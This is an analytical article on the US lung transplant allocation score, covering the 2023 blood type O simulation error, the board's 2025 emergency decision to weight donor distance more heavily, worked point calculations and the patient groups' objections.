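The survey's influence is clearest in the balance between urgency and survival. The adopted score weights them equally, and survey participants nearly did too, giving urgency 18% and survival 19%. Committee members had favoured urgency by 27% to 10%. The adopted score also gives distance the same 10% weight as participants did, but it gives prior living donors less than half the weight participants did.

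The adopted weights are somewhat closer to the survey's weights than to the committee's first answers. About 12% of the total weight would have to move to turn the survey's weights into the adopted ones. Starting from the committee's first answers, 16% would have to move, assuming the corrected 19% for hard-to-match patients. This difference does not prove that the survey changed anyone's mind.

### The blood type error

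Results from the first months after the change were mostly good. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, lung transplants rose by 15.9%. The number of candidates who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 52 to 30. But transplants for people with blood type O fell from 308 to 276. If they had risen at the overall rate, there would have been about 357.

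Patients with type O blood can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The simulation used to design the score had not screened out incompatible blood types, an error that came to light in July 2023. Simulated type O patients could therefore get lungs that real ones could not, which hid their need for more points. The live system did screen for blood type, so the error affected patients' priority but not the compatibility of the lungs they were offered.

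This happened because the simulation incorrectly estimated which patients were hard to match. A better survey would not have prevented it, since participants were saying how much being hard to match should count, not which patients it applied to.

The board approved a new rating scale for blood type on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later. Type O candidates got 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that type O transplants rose by 11.6% in the first three months, while waiting-list death rates stayed similar or fell for every blood type. A three-month comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of donors. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that type O patients were still at a disadvantage.

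The median distance from donor to transplant hospital also rose, from 193 nautical miles before the new score to 344 in the first months after it and 417 after the blood type correction.

### Why the board returned to distance

Organ procurement organisations are supposed to offer organs in the order of the ranked list. The network calls skipping candidates "allocation out of sequence". HRSA found that the practice had increased since the 2023 score came in. At a committee meeting in November 2025, HRSA representatives said that it had affected one in five organs the year before, including about 15% of lungs, and about 90% of patients on the waiting list.

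When the lung committee met on 14 October 2025, it was preparing a separate plan to improve access for type O patients, according to OPTN (2025). The board decided to address logistics first, because extra priority for type O patients might achieve little if procurement organisations skipped them anyway. It asked for ways to reduce travel and the number of transplant programmes near the top of each list, on the theory that staff are more likely to abandon a long and scattered list.

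According to OPTN (2025), the committee's options included implementing changes that the board had already approved. The board asked for a policy proposal by 20 November.

On 17 November the committee looked at simulations of three new distance scales, each with its own suggested weight. All three shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles.

| Option | Weight on distance | Scale | Programmes among the first 25 candidates (16 under the existing score) | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
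|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | Falls to 50% of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 14 | Roughly stable |
| 2 | 15% | Falls to 25% of the points over the same range | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| 3 | 10% | Full points for the first 100 nautical miles, then falls to 25% between 400 and 1,000 | 15 | More noticeable rise |

In the argument that followed, recorded in OPTN (2025), HRSA's representative said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation most, and not in the West, where it had changed little. That pattern fits HRSA's explanation, but a committee member replied that compliance had improved over the previous two months although the score had not changed.

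Another member doubted that distance was the cause of the delays. Programmes have an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each candidate, so working through 20 candidates could take 11 hours whatever the distance. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, warned that the change could even make skipping more common, as programmes tried to make up for the access their short and type O patients had lost. The representative added that short patients, who are more often women, already have lower transplant rates.

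All 12 members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on one. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained.

Three days later, the board adopted option 2 by 30 votes to 2 as an emergency action. OPTN (2025) reports that the board had seen data showing that out-of-sequence allocation was already nearing the level seen before the 2023 score was introduced. Members discussed whether the improvement would last once people no longer felt watched. They also wanted to restart work on similar scores for other organs.

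### What 750 nautical miles cost a candidate

The change took effect on 7 May 2026. It raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and multiplied every other weight by 85/90, so urgency and survival went from 25% each to 23.61%. It also replaced two distance scales, one for travel costs and one for other effects of distance, with a single new one. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives all the formulas. For a distance of d nautical miles between 400 and 1,000, the new one simplifies to

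points = 15 × (0.85 − (d − 400)/1,000)

A candidate 800 nautical miles from the donor gets 15 × 0.45 = 6.75 points. A candidate 50 nautical miles away, where a different part of the scale applies, gets 15 × 0.98 = 14.70. The difference is 7.95 points.

Under the old rules, each of the two scales was worth up to 5 points. At 50 nautical miles they gave 4.92 each, or 9.83 in total before rounding. At 800 the travel scale gave 3.96. The other scale, for distances of 90 nautical miles or more, was

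points = 5 × 0.875 / (1 + e^(0.0025 × (d − 1,500)))

which gives 3.73 at 800. The total there was 7.69, so the same 750 nautical miles cost only 2.15 points.

The next table separates the effect of the higher weight from the effect of the new curve. Its middle column shows what would have happened if the board had raised the weight to 15% but kept the old curves.

| Distance from the donor (nautical miles) | Old curves, 10% weight | Old curves, 15% weight | New curve, 15% weight |
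|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.83 | 14.75 | 14.70 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 800 | 7.69 | 11.53 | 6.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |

The last two columns are almost the same at 50 and 400 nautical miles but differ sharply beyond that. Under the original weight and curve, a candidate 800 nautical miles away scored 2.15 points lower than one 50 nautical miles away. Raising the weight alone would have widened that gap to 3.22 points, and changing the curve alone would have widened it to 5.30. The committee's simulations also suggest that the curve mattered more than the weight, since option 3 shortened journeys by about as much as the other options without any increase in weight.

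The curve also determines which patient ranks higher in some cases. Suppose a type O candidate is 800 nautical miles from a type O donor, and an otherwise identical type A candidate is 50 nautical miles away. The type O candidate's blood type advantage was 4.70 points under the old rules and is now 4.43.

| Rule | Advantage for blood type | Cost of distance | Type O candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
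| Old curves, 10% weight | 4.70 | 2.15 | +2.55 |
| Old curves, 15% weight | 4.43 | 3.22 | +1.21 |
| New curve, 10% weight | 4.70 | 5.30 | −0.60 |
| New curve, 15% weight | 4.43 | 7.95 | −3.52 |

The new curve reverses the order by itself, whereas the higher weight alone would have left the type O candidate ahead. Under the old rules, this candidate would have stayed ahead at distances of up to about 1,600 nautical miles, but that limit is now about 565.

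A similar calculation works for urgency. Suppose the nearby candidate is expected to survive the whole next year without a transplant. An otherwise identical candidate 800 nautical miles away used to rank first only if expected to survive less than about 238 days of that year without one. The threshold is now about 115 days.

The board's resolution specifies the 15% but not the curve, which was the larger part of the change and appears only in the accompanying policy text.

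### The dispute and the board's next vote

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, wrote to HRSA and the network with the support of 17 other patient groups. It objected that the board had acted without consulting the public and had overridden a unanimous committee. It also argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself and that reducing the points for blood type and height would increase deaths among the patients who are hardest to match.

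The objection about consultation is strong, because the board had time to hold the comment period first. Nearly six months passed between the emergency vote and the change taking effect, and the later comment period lasted about six weeks, from 20 May to 3 July.

The claim about deaths is stronger than the evidence supports, because the simulated rise for option 2 was small enough to be due to chance. But the registry's representative had warned that waiting-list deaths might not capture all the harm, since patients who wait longer can be much sicker by the time they get a transplant.

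The Foundation was also only partly right about how the change hurts hard-to-match patients. Type O candidates lost about a quarter of a point of their advantage over type A, while the penalty for a donor 750 nautical miles away grew by almost six points. Hard-to-match patients have fewer suitable donors, so they are more likely to need one who is far away. Restoring their points while keeping the new distance curve would therefore do little for them.

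Independent research supports the concern about distance. Cleveland Clinic's *New analysis finds geographical differences in access to donor lungs transplants* (2026) describes a study in *CHEST* that found a patient's location still affected access under the 2023 score. The researchers also modelled the 2026 change and, according to RT Magazine, found that policies emphasising distance push hard-to-match patients, such as those with type O blood, further down the list.

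Many of the public comments under OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* follow the Foundation's template, but some add their own details. A woman in Iowa who received new lungs in 1999 wrote that no hospital in her state did lung transplants at the time, and that she feared longer waits for people who live far from a major hospital. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington said the change would reduce access for patients in their states and called for its suspension.

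One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, first stressed the loss of equity and then partly changed his mind. He argued that a higher weight on distance might weaken the incentive to list patients and keep them waiting when they are extremely ill. He accepted that deaths on the waiting list might rise in the short term, but thought patients might live longer overall if they received transplants at an earlier stage. He also noted, correctly, that cutting the other weights proportionally leaves their balance unchanged, but this does not address the new curve. He offered no data on whether programmes would respond as he expects.

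Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation said that nearly 350 people had used its platform to comment. As with any open call for comments, that number can't show what most patients think.

Under the board's resolution, the emergency policy will expire in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after considering the comments. The agendas for the board's meetings on 16 July and 20 August 2026 include no item on the lung score, although the August agenda includes a separate proposal on out-of-sequence offers.

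The network plans to compare results since 7 May 2026 with those from four earlier periods. One of these, from August 2025 to early May 2026, covers the months when the practice was under scrutiny but the old distance scales still applied. Comparing only with 2024 would attribute to the new scale improvements that came before it. Even compared with the later period, any further decline could come from continued scrutiny or better list management by procurement organisations. At a meeting on 5 June, a board member asked for a public dashboard showing out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, which would help in judging the lung change. HRSA was still developing the dashboard, according to OPTN (2026).
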